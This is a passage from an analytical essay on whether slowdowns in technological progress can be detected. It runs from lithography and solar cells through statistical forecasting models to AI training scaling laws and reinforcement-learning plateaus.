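| Processor energy efficiency | about 200 times the H100 | H100 (2023) | 0.5% | Growth slowed in about 2000, far below the limit |

### The limit that kept moving

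A forecast based on a correct physical formula can still be wrong. Chipmakers print circuits by shining light through a patterned mask onto silicon coated with a light-sensitive chemical, a process called *optical lithography*. From 1977, experts repeatedly predicted that it was about to reach its limit. In *Of Life Cycles Real and Imaginary* (1994), the economist Rebecca Henderson used interviews with more than a hundred people in the industry to investigate why these predictions were wrong.

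The experts relied on a standard result in optics, the Rayleigh criterion:

$$\text{smallest feature} = k_1 \times \frac{\text{wavelength}}{\text{numerical aperture}}$$

The numerical aperture measures the size of the lens, and k₁ depends on the chemicals and the manufacturing process. Experts thought that 0.24 microns (thousandths of a millimetre) was about the shortest practical wavelength, and assumed that k₁ was 1.

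They also argued against larger lenses because these have a smaller *depth of focus* (the margin for error in the distance between lens and silicon). When k₁ is 1, the ratio of the depth of focus to the smallest feature is 0.5 divided by the numerical aperture. Chipmakers needed this ratio to be at least 3, so the aperture couldn't exceed 0.167 and the smallest possible feature was 0.24/0.167, or 1.44 microns.

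| Assumptions | Wavelength (microns) | Numerical aperture | k₁ | Smallest feature (microns) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Late 1970s | 0.24 | 0.167 | 1.0 | 1.44 |
| Larger lenses | 0.24 | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.48 |
| Larger lenses and better processing | 0.24 | 0.50 | 0.5 | 0.24 |

Japan's Nikon and Canon made lenses that experts had thought impossible, and chipmakers learned to work with a depth-of-focus ratio of only 1. Better chemicals and tighter control reduced k₁ to 0.8 in factories and below 0.5 in laboratories. The formula was right throughout, but the experts had treated the performance of the day as a permanent limit.

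By the time Henderson wrote, experts had moved the limit to about 0.2 microns and expected chipmakers to replace optical lithography at the leading edge within three or four years. They were wrong again, and chipmakers later printed features smaller than 0.05 microns with ultraviolet light. These false alarms were expensive, since IBM alone spent more than a billion dollars on X-ray lithography, the expected successor.

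Henderson concluded that a technology's limits depend on its components, its users and related technologies as well as on physics. This is a strong objection to the lithography forecasts, because engineers could change everything on the right-hand side of the lithography formula. It is a weaker objection to the Shockley–Queisser and Betz limits, since engineers can't change sunlight or the band gap of silicon, and the Betz limit contains no adjustable quantities. The ceiling for processors is closer to the lithography case, which is a good reason for the wide range that Ho and colleagues give. They mention that an industry roadmap in their own field predicted in the early 2000s that current leaking through idle transistors would soon dominate power use, but a new shape of transistor prevented it.

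### Stalls far below the limit

Many stalls begin long before a physical limit matters. The efficiency of silicon solar cells levelled off at about 14% in the early 1960s, less than half of the physical limit. The cells were used mainly in space, and progress resumed a decade later when COMSAT, an American satellite company, applied methods that chipmakers had developed in the meantime.

Solar panels for use on the ground stalled for a different reason. According to Lindmayer (1985), of the solar company Solarex, cost per watt became the main concern in the 1970s, and manufacturers often sacrificed efficiency to lower it. A version of COMSAT's 1974 cell with cheap printed contacts became the industry standard in the early 1980s and dominated production for about 30 years. Laboratories raised the efficiency record from 17% to 25% over much the same period, but the better designs cost too much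 to make. The gap between a commercial panel and the physical limit was therefore a poor guide to how fast panels would improve.

Airliners and Dutch wheat fit this pattern too, since neither drag nor the crop's potential yield ruled out further gains.

A warning set at 80% of the physical limit would have come less than ten years before silicon cells' record efficiency went flat in 1999, since they passed that threshold in the 1990s. But it would have missed silicon's stall in the 1960s and gallium arsenide's, which began at 75%. A 70% threshold would have caught the gallium arsenide stall, but it would also have triggered a warning for silicon in the second half of the 1980s, more than ten years before the record went flat.

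Distance to the limit may be more useful once a plateau has begun, because it shows whether there is room for growth to resume. The three plateaus in solar cells, at 48%, 75% and 85% of the limit, all ended. But growth also requires someone willing to pay for the improvement. Gerber and colleagues' results for crops suggest watching how quickly the limit is being approached as well as how far away it is.

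## Can a slowdown be told from noise across many technologies?

For many technologies, it takes more than ten years of data to tell a halved rate of improvement from random variation. Combining data from dozens of technologies would make a shared slowdown much easier to detect. It could also show how often slowdowns lead to stalls, but existing datasets leave out many technologies that stalled.

### What the databases include

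In *Statistical Basis for Predicting Technological Progress*, Nagy, Farmer and colleagues (2013) used the Performance Curve Database, which records the cost and production of 62 technologies, from transistors to beer. They included all the data they could find in which the unit sold kept the same function and cost and production were both recorded for at least ten consecutive years. The longest record covers 39 years.

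In *How predictable is technological progress?*, Farmer and Lafond (2015) started with 66 technologies, mostly from the same database. They dropped 13 whose costs had not fallen by a statistically significant amount over the whole record, including nuclear power, crude oil and cane sugar. About three-quarters of the remaining 53 are chemicals. Many of the chemical records come from a 1972 BCG book, so they stop just before the oil price rises of the 1970s.

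A third collection measures performance more broadly, for example in watts per dollar for solar panels. *Quantitative empirical trends in technical performance* (Magee, Basnet and colleagues, 2014) analysed 28 fields of technology. *Functional performance improvement data and patent sets for 30 technology domains* (Triulzi and Magee, 2020) added two more and published all 398 readings, about 13 per field.

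Stalled technologies can be left out of these collections. A product that fails within ten years never qualifies for the first database, and researchers rarely chart the costs of forgotten products. Farmer and Lafond's significance test removes others because their average improvement is too small. A technology with typical noise that improved by 10% a year for five years and then stalled for fifteen would usually fail the test, while one that improved at that rate for ten years and then stalled for ten would usually pass.

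Triulzi and Magee's growth rates have a different problem, because they come only from record-breaking readings. A technology that stops setting records adds no more points, so the data don't show its plateau. Their aircraft series grows by 12% a year from 1926 to 1975 and fits an exponential curve almost perfectly, although airliner speeds had been flat since 1958. The series measures passengers multiplied by speed, and that product kept rising as aircraft got bigger. Their series for magnetic disks ends in 2003, a year before growth slowed, so it omits the clearest case of a slowdown that preceded a stall.

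Magee and colleagues found good exponential fits in all 28 fields. From this and similar evidence, Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020) conclude in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies* that each technology's rate is close to constant and that S-shaped stretches don't last. The evidence supports this well for technologies that kept setting records, but it gives little information about how often technologies stop setting them.

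### Progress as a random walk

Farmer and Lafond did more than fit curves to the past. They built a model of how costs change and tested its forecasts. If y is the natural logarithm of a technology's cost, then:

$$y_t = y_{t-1} - g + n_t$$

Each year the logarithm of cost falls by g, the technology's usual rate of improvement, plus or minus a random shock n. The shocks have a standard deviation of K. At K = 0.1, costs in a typical year end up about 10% above or below where the trend would have taken them.

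The shocks are permanent, which makes this a *random walk with drift*. After a bad year, costs start falling again from a higher level and don't return to their earlier trend. The usual method of fitting a straight line to the logarithms assumes that costs do return to the line. Farmer and Lafond found that the random walk forecast better on average, especially over short periods.

They also allowed a bad year to affect the next one. In that version, each shock is a new random amount v plus a fraction θ of the previous year's:

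$$n_t = v_t + \theta\, v_{t-1}$$

To forecast, they averaged the improvement over the past m years and assumed that it would continue. The average depends only on the first and last readings, because everything between them cancels out. A forecast made τ years ahead can then be wrong for two reasons. New shocks accumulate, and the estimated rate was never exactly right. If the shocks are independent, the expected squared error is:

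$$K^2\left(\tau + \frac{\tau^2}{m}\right)$$

The first term comes from the new shocks and the second from the error in the rate. The second term dominates for forecasts more than m years ahead.

For each possible past date, Farmer and Lafond then used the six most recent readings at that time to forecast every later year, up to 20 years ahead. This produced 6,391 forecasts. They divided each error by the technology's own noise so that they could compare technologies as different as transistors and beer. Because the forecasts overlap, Farmer and Lafond also repeated the whole exercise many times with artificial data to see how much the results could vary by chance.

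The errors grew with τ much as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as independent shocks would produce. Setting θ to 0.63 for every technology removed this discrepancy. The values of θ estimated from the records average only about 0.25, and the difference has no settled explanation. Real changes in the rate of improvement would also enlarge the errors, and could look like correlated shocks in a model that assumes constant rates.

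### Can forecasters trust a constant rate?

The best evidence for constant rates comes from varying the number of years of data used to estimate them. If rates changed often, forecasts based only on recent years would be more accurate than forecasts that also used older data. Farmer and Lafond found that forecast errors shrank as they went from 4 years of data to 16, by roughly as much as a constant rate implies. They acknowledge that some trends broke, but not often or severely enough to make forecasting impossible.

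The one hint of slowing was that actual progress tended to be a little slower than forecast at longer horizons. The difference was not significant up to 11 years ahead. Beyond that there was some evidence of a bias, though few records are long enough to check. The true bias could be larger, since Farmer and Lafond removed technologies that didn't improve overall.

A constant rate is therefore a sensible forecast, but its margin of error is very wide. If a technology improves by 10% a year, with K = 0.1 and θ = 0.63, an observer with 30 years of data would have a central forecast of a 63% fall in costs over the next ten years. Two standard errors either side give a range from a 2% fall to an 86% fall. Ten years with no improvement would lie only just outside that range.

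Using data up to 2013, Farmer and Lafond forecast that solar module prices would keep falling by about 10% a year, but they gave a 5% chance that modules would cost as much in 2030 as in 2013.

### How long it takes to detect a slowdown

The model also gives a simple formula for detection time. Suppose that the earlier rate is known exactly and then falls by an amount d. After n years at the new rate, the average of the yearly changes has a standard error of K/√n. The slowdown reaches two standard errors, a common threshold for statistical significance, when:

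$$d = \frac{2K}{\sqrt{n}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad n = \frac{4K^2}{d^2}$$

If K is 0.1 and the rate halves from 10% to 5%, detecting the change takes 16 years. If K is 0.2 and the rate halves from 50% to 25%, it takes under three. The threshold used earlier for chips, aircraft and crops was a doubling time longer by half, which means the rate falls by only a third. Detecting that smaller change takes 2.25 times as long, or 36 years in the first example.

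Farmer and Lafond found that technologies that improve faster are also noisier, so a slowdown in them is only somewhat easier to detect. The noise, K, averaged about 0.02 plus 0.76 times the yearly rate of improvement. A typical technology improving by 50% a year would therefore have K = 0.4, not 0.2, and detecting a halving of its rate would take ten years, compared with about fifteen for one improving by 10% a year.

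Correlated shocks lengthen the wait because a run of bad years is then more likely to happen by chance. Lafond, Bailey and colleagues (2017), in *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?*, give an approximate factor for the increase in squared error, which also applies to the detection time:

$$\frac{(1+\theta)^2}{1+\theta^2}$$

This factor is about 1.5 when θ is 0.25 and 1.9 when θ is 0.63, so the 16 years become 24 or 30. The next table applies the formula to some of the technologies in Lafond and colleagues' data.

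| Technology | Improvement per year | Noise (K) | Years to detect a halving, independent shocks | Years if θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transistors | 50% | 0.24 | 4 | 7 |
| Hard disks | 59% | 0.31 | 4 | 9 |
| DRAM memory | 45% | 0.38 | 12 | 22 |
| Milk, US | 2.0% | 0.023 | 21 | 40 |
| Wind turbines, Denmark | 3.8% | 0.047 | 24 | 47 |
| Solar modules | 12% | 0.15 | 26 | 49 |
| Primary aluminium | 2.2% | 0.08 | 210 | 400 |

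Even these waits are too short, because nobody knows the earlier rate exactly. An estimate from m years of data has its own standard error of K/√m. If n₀ is the detection time when the earlier rate is known, the real detection time n satisfies:

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n_0} - \frac{1}{m}$$

When m is no larger than n₀, the equation has no solution. The earlier rate is then so uncertain that no amount of later data could show the change at two standard errors.

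| Years of earlier data | 10% to 5%, K = 0.1 | The same, θ = 0.63 | 50% to 25%, K = 0.2 | The same, θ = 0.63 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | never | never | 3.4 | 9.5 |
| 30 | 34 | never | 2.8 | 5.8 |
| 60 | 22 | 62 | 2.7 | 5.3 |
| Rate known exactly | 16 | 30 | 2.6 | 4.9 |

Farmer and Lafond's records often have only 15 or 20 data points, so in most of them it would be impossible to detect a 10% rate of improvement falling by half. A complete stop is easier to detect, but with 30 years of earlier data and correlated shocks, an observer would still need about ten years without improvement to notice that a 10% rate had dropped to zero.

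At the detection time, the observer has only an even chance of seeing a significant result, because noise is as likely to hide part of the slowdown as to exaggerate it. Reaching an 80% chance takes about twice as long when the earlier rate is known. The formula also assumes that the observer chose the date of the change in advance. Someone who looks at the chart first and picks the year when growth seems to have dropped will find "significant" slowdowns far too often. Structural-break tests can correct for this by allowing for the number of possible dates. In *From Sputnik to Starship*, a study of launch costs, a structural-break test suggested that costs had fallen more with each doubling of the total payload sent to orbit since 2010 than before.

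Crop yields are an exception because shocks such as drought usually don't lower them for good. Agronomists can therefore confirm a plateau sooner than the random-walk formula suggests.

### What pooling can and can't detect

Suppose the rate halved from 10% to 5% in all 53 technologies at once, each with K = 0.1 and independent shocks. The average of their yearly changes would have about a fiftieth of the variance of the yearly changes in a single technology. If the earlier rates were known, one year of data would be enough to detect the slowdown, compared with 16 years for one technology.

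In practice the shocks aren't independent. Most of the 53 technologies are chemicals, and a rise in the price of oil would raise many of their costs at once, which might look like a general slowdown. The average also wouldn't show which technologies had slowed. Testing all 53 separately at two standard errors would be expected to show about one slowdown by chance, even if no rate had changed.

### Does production give an earlier sign?

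A change in production could be easier to see than a change in costs. According to *Wright's law*, named after a 1936 study of aircraft manufacturing, a product's cost falls by a fixed percentage each time cumulative production (the total made so far) doubles. Lafond and colleagues tested this on 51 technologies with a version of the random-walk model:

$$y_t - y_{t-1} = -w\,(x_t - x_{t-1}) + \text{noise}$$

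Here x is the logarithm of cumulative production and w measures how strongly costs respond to it. For solar modules w was 0.38, so each doubling of cumulative production reduced the price by about 23%.

Wright's law predicted costs only slightly better than assuming a constant rate of improvement, even though Lafond and colleagues gave it the true future production figures, which no real forecaster would have. This is because production usually grows exponentially, and cumulative production grows even more smoothly. If production grows by about 10% a year, cumulative production fluctuates only about a fifth as much as production does. A forecast based on cumulative production is therefore almost the same as one based on time.

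Nagy and colleagues had found much the same with 62 technologies. The differences between the rival laws were about a tenth as large as the differences between technologies. They also tried a model combining time with cumulative production, which fitted past data well but forecast so poorly that they excluded it from the final comparison. Explaining a slowdown by adding variables afterwards carries the same risk.

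The two laws would give different forecasts if production stopped growing. Suppose a factory's output has grown at rate r for a long time and then stays level. Under Wright's law, the rate of cost improvement halves after 1/r years, because each year's output is a shrinking share of cumulative output. For solar modules, whose production grew by about 32% a year, that would take about three years. By the formula above, with independent shocks and a known earlier rate, detecting an end to production growth would take less than two years, compared with 26 for detecting a halving of the price trend.

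But there is little evidence that this sign works. The database contains few technologies whose production fell, and Nagy and colleagues say that it has too few cases of irregular growth to tell the two laws apart. Lafond and colleagues stress that nobody has established that production causes costs to fall. Lower prices also increase sales, so costs could start falling more slowly first, which would then slow the growth of production. Magee and colleagues found fields that improved exponentially even though their patent counts did not grow exponentially. Patents and production are different measures of effort, but this finding is evidence against the idea that steady progress always needs steadily growing effort.

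Patents could provide a separate sign of a slowdown. In *Quantitative Determination of Technological Improvement from Patent Data*, Benson and Magee (2015) found that fields whose patents received more citations within three years of publication tended to improve faster, with a correlation of 0.76 across 28 fields. This helps distinguish fast-improving technologies from slow ones, but they did not test whether early citations fall when a particular technology slows down.

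### A test of whether slowdowns predict stalls

None of these studies tests whether a technology that slows is more likely to stall. Nagy, Farmer, Lafond and their colleagues scored cost forecasts, and Magee's group estimated long-run rates of improvement. AI Impacts surveyed plateaus and recorded when progress stopped, but didn't compare technologies that had slowed beforehand with those that hadn't. Gerber and colleagues made that kind of comparison for crops, but they used closing yield gaps as the sign of a coming stall.

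A proper test would need rules that researchers fixed before looking at the results. One possible set is:

| Choice | Rule |
|---|---|
| Technologies | A random sample of those in use at the cut-off date, including any that later left the market |
| Cut-off dates | The end of 1985 and the end of 2005, using only data available by then to look for the sign |
| Sign | Growth in the ten years before the cut-off is less than two-thirds of growth in the ten years before that |
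| Outcome | Within ten years of the cut-off, the start of a decade in which growth averages less than a quarter of its rate over the 20 years before the cut-off |
| Scoring | The share of stalls that the sign preceded, compared with the share of other technologies that showed it |

Singh and colleagues sorted 97% of American patents into 1,757 fields, whether or not anyone had measured progress in them. To build a sample, researchers could draw fields at random from the patents granted before each cut-off and then look for performance data. They would have to note the best product on sale every year, including years when no product set a new record. Technologies that left the market should form a separate group, since a product that nobody makes any more has neither kept improving nor clearly stalled.

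The scoring needs a comparison with chance. A technology that improves by 10% a year, with K = 0.1 and θ = 0.63, has about a one in four chance of showing the sign at the cut-off even if its rate never changes. Some technologies would also appear to stall by chance. Researchers could run Farmer and Lafond's model with constant rates, apply the same rules to the simulated technologies, and check whether slowdowns predict stalls better in the real data than in the simulations. They could repeat the test with stricter versions of the sign, or with falling returns and distance to a limit.

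The sample would also have to be large. Suppose, as in the earlier invented example, that the sign appears in 80% of technologies that stall and 50% of the rest. With 53 technologies, of which 30% stall, the difference between the two groups would typically be a little over two standard errors. If only 10% stall, it would be about one and a half. At that 10% rate, reaching three standard errors would take about 190 technologies, and more if many of them came from the same industry.

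Each record would have to cover 40 years, 20 before the cut-off and 20 after. Of the 66 records that Farmer and Lafond started with, only those for milk, primary aluminium and primary magnesium are that long.

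## What do falling gains per unit of compute say about AI training?

Each extra unit of compute used in AI training brings a smaller improvement than the one before. *Scaling laws*, the formulas that describe training, predict this at every scale, so falling gains alone can't warn of a stall. A model that does worse than its scaling law predicts is a more useful sign, but an error in the law can produce the same shortfall.

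### How loss depends on compute

A language model learns by predicting the next *token*, a word or part of a word, in a large body of text. Its *loss* is its average error in these predictions. At a loss of 2, the model typically gives the correct token a probability of about 14%. Training compute depends on the number of parameters N (the adjustable numbers inside the model) and the number of training tokens D. Training takes about six arithmetic operations, or FLOP, per parameter per token:

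$$C \approx 6ND$$

In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues found that loss fell as a power of compute, with an exponent of about 0.05. Across eight orders of magnitude of compute, each doubling lowered the loss by about 3.4%. They recommended using most of any extra compute for larger models and only a little for more data.

Two years later, in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022) trained more than 400 models and concluded that model size and data should grow in equal proportion. To test this, they trained Chinchilla with the same compute as an earlier model, Gopher, but with a quarter as many parameters and over four times as much text. Chinchilla did better on a wide range of tests. Kaplan and colleagues had missed the need to scale data equally partly because they used the same schedule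 of learning rates (the sizes of the adjustments made to a model during training) for runs of every length, which made training on less data look worse than it was.

Hoffmann and colleagues described the loss with this equation:

$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}}$$

The second term is the error due to the model's limited size, and the third is the error due to limited training data. E is the *irreducible loss*, which would remain even if model size and training data were unlimited. It exists because a sentence can usually continue in several ways, so text is not fully predictable.

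The published values of these constants were wrong. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, reconstructed 240 of the results from the position and colour of dots in a chart, then refitted the equation. The original fitting program had averaged the errors instead of adding them up, which made it stop too early. Rounding β from 0.2849 to 0.28 had made the fit worse. The published equation implied training on about 70 tokens per parameter, but the corrected one implies about 20, which matches the ratio used for Chinchilla itself.

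### Why the return always falls

To find how loss depends on compute alone, suppose that a developer splits each budget between N and D in the best possible way. Substituting D = C/6N into the equation and setting the derivative with respect to N to zero gives:

$$\frac{\alpha A}{N^{\alpha}} = \frac{\beta B}{D^{\beta}} \qquad\Longrightarrow\qquad N \propto C^{\beta/(\alpha+\beta)}$$

The size term A/N^α therefore shrinks as C to the power −αβ/(α+β). The data term stays in a fixed ratio to it, so both shrink at the same rate:

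$$L = E + K\,C^{-\gamma}, \qquad \gamma = \frac{\alpha\beta}{\alpha+\beta}$$

K is a constant. The part of the loss above E is the *reducible loss*. The last three rows below are calculated from the fitted values.

| | Original fit, unrounded | Corrected fit |
|---|---|---|
| Irreducible loss E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| α (model size) | 0.339 | 0.348 |
| β (data) | 0.285 | 0.366 |
| γ (compute) | 0.155 | 0.178 |
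| Reducible loss removed by ten times the compute | 30% | 34% |
| Extra compute needed to halve the reducible loss | 88-fold | 49-fold |

The next table shows what the corrected fit predicts as compute grows. The lower rows go far beyond the experiments, whose fixed compute budgets ranged from 6 × 10¹⁸ to 3 × 10²¹ FLOP.

| Compute (FLOP) | Reducible loss | Total loss | Gain from the last tenfold increase | Gain per extra 10²¹ FLOP |
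|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 0.488 | 2.306 | | |
| 10²² | 0.324 | 2.141 | 0.164 | 0.018 |
| 10²³ | 0.215 | 2.032 | 0.109 | 0.0012 |
| 10²⁴ | 0.143 | 1.960 | 0.072 | 0.00008 |
| 10²⁵ | 0.095 | 1.912 | 0.048 | 0.000005 |
| 10²⁶ | 0.063 | 1.880 | 0.032 | 0.0000004 |

The return on an extra FLOP drops about 15-fold with each row, so an observer at 10²² FLOP would have had as much reason to announce diminishing returns as one at 10²⁶. Diminishing returns are certain to appear whether or not a stall is coming, so by Bayes' rule, seeing them does not change the probability of a stall. Falling research productivity was a weak sign because it is nearly universal, and falling returns to compute are an even weaker sign.

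### When a model falls short of the curve

If falling returns are normal, the warning sign is a loss higher than the scaling law predicts. But the law has to be right, and leaving out E, the irreducible loss, is enough to make ordinary progress look like a breakdown. A power law without E is a straight line on a chart with logarithmic axes, but when E is included, only the reducible loss follows a straight line, as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) explains, and the total loss flattens towards E.

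Assuming the corrected fit is exactly true, the table compares that fit's losses with two forecasts. One is a straight line through the first two points, with no E, and the other is from the original fit.

| Compute (FLOP) | True loss | Forecast without E | Forecast from the original fit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10²¹ | 2.306 | 2.306 | 2.295 |
| 10²² | 2.141 | 2.141 | 2.115 |
| 10²³ | 2.032 | 1.988 | 1.988 |
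| 10²⁴ | 1.960 | 1.847 | 1.900 |
| 10²⁵ | 1.912 | 1.715 | 1.838 |
| 10²⁶ | 1.880 | 1.593 | 1.795 |

Someone relying on either forecast would see progress fall further behind it, even though the true law never changed. By 10²⁵ FLOP, the straight line is below the irreducible loss, which no model can reach. The original fit is only 0.01 too low at 10²¹ FLOP, but at 10²⁶ FLOP its error is larger than the improvement from the last hundredfold increase in compute.

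The first problem seems to affect the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Scaling Paradox* (Forethought, 2025), which observes that Chinchilla's loss curve is not quite straight on logarithmic axes and concludes that it scales even worse than a power law. A constant E alone would produce a bend like that. E may not explain all of the bend, since Hoffmann and colleagues also found some curvature in how the best model size grows with compute, which their equation doesn't predict.

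Other formulas might fit better than the Chinchilla equation, which gives model size and data separate terms. *Skaling* (2026) tests an equation in which the two interact. In the forecasts furthest from the fitted data, the Chinchilla equation's error was about six times as large as this equation's on one selection of training runs, but nearly the same on another. An apparent departure from the predicted trend could therefore mean only that the analyst chose the wrong equation.

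Kaplan and colleagues estimated where their scaling law would fail. In their recipe, training data grew slowly with compute, so at some point the law would predict a lower loss than that much data could support. They put this point at about 10²⁴ FLOP, give or take a factor of ten, and conjectured that language models might reach their best possible performance there. GPT-4, which used about 2 × 10²⁵ FLOP by the estimate in Forethought's essay, was a clear improvement on its predecessors.

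The limit depended on how fast training data was assumed to grow with compute. If data grows with the square root of compute, as Hoffmann and colleagues recommended, the contradiction almost disappears. Forecasters of optical lithography made a similar mistake when they assumed that lenses would not improve.

Outsiders would find it hard to detect a real departure from the predicted trend. If going from 10²⁴ to 10²⁵ FLOP brought only half the expected gain, the loss would be 0.024 higher than predicted. But the standard error of E alone is 0.03, and a forecast depends more on E the further it goes beyond the data. A company could detect a departure more easily by training a series of smaller models with the same data and methods as its largest one. Companies rarely publish those losses, however, so the public usually must judge progress by what the models can do.

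### Why a small gain in accuracy can be worth a lot

Loss is an average over all tokens, most of which have little to do with whether a model can complete a task. Kaplan and colleagues suggested that even a small reduction toward the irreducible loss might greatly improve quality.

Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, make a more precise argument about long tasks. Suppose that a model gets each step right with probability p, that steps are independent, and that a single mistake ruins the task. The chance of completing H steps is p^H. Setting this equal to a required success rate s gives:

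$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

| Accuracy per step | Steps completed with 50% success |
|---|---|
| 90% | 7 |
| 99% | 69 |
| 99.5% | 138 |
| 99.9% | 693 |

Raising a model's accuracy per step from 99% to 99.9% adds less than one percentage point to its score on a test of single steps, but lets it complete tasks ten times as long. Each halving of the error rate doubles that length, so scores on a benchmark of short questions can look nearly flat while the model becomes able to do much longer work.

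To test this, Sinha and colleagues gave models a list of common five-letter words, each paired with a number. Each turn, the model received one word, looked up its number and added it to a running total. The task needed no planning or outside knowledge. All but the two smallest of the seven models were nearly perfect on the first step, yet even the best model, with 32 billion parameters, fell below 50% accuracy within 15 turns. Larger models stayed accurate for many more turns than smaller ones, although the researchers tested too few sizes to fit a scaling law.

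Another test measured how many words 2025 models could add up in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 managed 2,176, Claude 4 Sonnet 432 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 120. By the formula, their accuracies per step were about 99.99%, 99.95% and 99.8%. A test of single steps would hardly distinguish them.

The formula assumes that accuracy stays constant, but Sinha and colleagues found that it fell as the task went on. To find out why, they replaced a model's earlier answers with artificial ones containing a chosen share of mistakes. The more mistakes these answers contained, the more new ones the model made. This also happened with larger models, but not with models that reason before answering. If the error rate starts at 1% and rises by 0.05 percentage points with each step, the number of steps in the table falls from 69 to about 36.

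The formula can underestimate how many steps a model can complete because it assumes that one mistake ruins the task. A model that fixes nine out of ten of its mistakes has a tenth of the original error rate, so at 99% accuracy it could complete about 690 steps. In real work, steps also vary in difficulty and more than one plan can be correct. Sinha and colleagues describe success on their task as necessary but not sufficient for long real-world work.

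The simple model may still be a reasonable approximation. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread*, Ord summarises his finding that a constant chance of failure for each minute a task would take a human can explain why AI agents succeed less often on longer tasks.

### Is the cost of compute the real problem?

Gains in accuracy are more valuable on longer tasks, but they don't take less compute. In Forethought's essay, Ord argues that the extra compute needed for each improvement is itself a bad sign. OpenAI's chart for o1, an early reasoning model, shows accuracy on a mathematics exam rising in a straight line against compute on a logarithmic scale, so steady gains required exponentially more compute. Computer scientists usually take this as a sign that a method is using brute force. Ord calls the scaling laws evidence of "poor but predictable scaling".

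Ord's best-known figure is that halving the loss takes a million times as much compute. It follows from Kaplan and colleagues' exponent of 0.05, since 2 to the power of 20 is about a million. But this figure is for the total loss, which includes a part that no model can remove. Applying it to the error "that's remaining", as Ord did when speaking to 80,000 Hours, makes scaling sound much worse than it is. Halving the reducible loss, the part that models can remove, takes about 49 times as much compute according to the corrected Chinchilla fit. Training compute rose roughly 70-fold from GPT-2 to GPT-3 and again from GPT-3 to GPT-4, according to Ord's figures. That would have been enough to halve the reducible loss each time if OpenAI had trained all three models as efficiently as Chinchilla.

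Ord's objection still holds after the correction, because three more halvings would take over 100,000 times as much compute, which costs money. He accepts that the expense could still be worthwhile, because the financial value of AI may grow much faster than its accuracy.

Sinha and colleagues' formula allows a rough check on how far compounding can offset the falling gains per unit of compute. Ord cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that training compute has grown fourfold a year, which would remove about 22% of the reducible loss each year. If errors per step fell in proportion to reducible loss, the length of task a model can complete would double every 2.8 years. Epoch also estimates that better algorithms cut the compute needed by a factor of three each year, which would shorten the doubling time to about 19 months. In the data that Sinha and colleagues cite, however, the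 length of software tasks doubled every seven months. Either errors on real tasks fall much faster than loss does, or most of the recent progress has come from something other than pre-training (the initial stage in which a model learns to predict text).

Part of that progress may be more expensive. *Listen to the posts*, a summary of Ord's series on scaling, notes that if the cost of completing tasks grows faster than their length, AI systems become less competitive with human workers even as they complete longer tasks. A chart of task length alone would not show this loss of competitiveness.

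Ord's argument also implies that compute budgets are more important to watch than the return on them. In chip research, a fixed number of researchers keeps building on earlier work, so progress slows gradually when their number stops growing. But a training run that starts from scratch with the same compute, data and methods as the last one will reach about the same loss. If compute stopped growing, the gains from adding it would end at once, and further improvement would have to come from better data and methods.

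### Ceilings in reinforcement learning

After pre-training, developers use *reinforcement learning*, in which a model attempts problems and becomes more likely to repeat whatever led to correct answers. This stage doesn't seem to follow the same kind of law. Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, spent more than 400,000 GPU-hours (hours of work by a single AI chip) on experiments, mostly with mathematics problems. They described the results with an S-curve:

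$$R = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^{B}}$$

R is the share of correct attempts on problems kept out of training, and R₀ is its starting value. A is now the ceiling, C_mid is the compute at which the model has made half its total gain, and B is how steeply the curve rises.

In their longest run, B was about 1.7 and the ceiling was about 0.65. With that value of B, two doublings of compute take a model from half of its total gain to 91%. After that, each doubling removes about 69% of the remaining distance to the ceiling, whereas a doubling in pre-training removes 12% of the reducible loss. A single run of this kind does stall, and the gain per doubling drops steeply beforehand, so falling returns are a useful signal that the run is about to stall.

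Khatri and colleagues tested their forecasts by fitting an S-curve to the first 50,000 GPU-hours of a run and continuing the run to 100,000. The S-curve predicted a ceiling of 0.645, close to where the run levelled off. A power law fitted to the same data predicted that the model would eventually solve everything. When they left out the first 5,000 hours, the power law's ceiling dropped to 0.74, while the S-curve's stayed the same.

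This looks like a counterexample to Sandberg and colleagues' warning about estimating ceilings from early data, but the test was fairly easy. The forecast covered only one doubling of compute, and the fitting method considered only ceilings between 0.45 and 0.80, so it could not have predicted perfect scores. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports that the plateau usually appears late, beyond the compute available to most training runs. Before then, the data fit about as well to a formula with no ceiling, in which each doubling of compute adds the same amount. Both formulas forecast reliably up to twice the compute in mathematics, but less so in coding and planning.

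The ceilings also change with the training method and the size of the model. In one of Khatri and colleagues' experiments, more precise arithmetic in the model's final layer raised the ceiling from 0.52 to 0.61. Training on larger batches of problems and allowing longer answers also raised it, though both slowed early progress. A larger model reached a much higher ceiling and overtook the smaller one with a sixth of the reinforcement-learning compute. Many other changes affected only how quickly a model approached its ceiling. A plateau in one run therefore does not show that the technology has reached its limit. When ferrite disk heads plateaued, the companies that gave up on them had mistaken the limit of their own methods for the limit of the technology.

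Raising performance through reinforcement learning may become too expensive before developers run out of better methods. In *How Well Does Reinforcement Learning Scale?*, Ord used benchmark results for OpenAI's reasoning models to compare reinforcement-learning compute with inference compute, which is the compute used when a model answers a question. He found that matching the gain from 100 times as much inference compute typically took 10,000 times as much reinforcement-learning compute. Developers could afford such increases at first because they started from a very low base. According to Khatri and colleagues, one early reasoning model, DeepSeek-R1-Zero, used only 3.75% as much compute for reinforcement learning as for pre-training. From there, a 27-fold increase would make the two about equal, and a 10,000-fold increase would make reinforcement learning 375 times as large as the original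 pre-training run.

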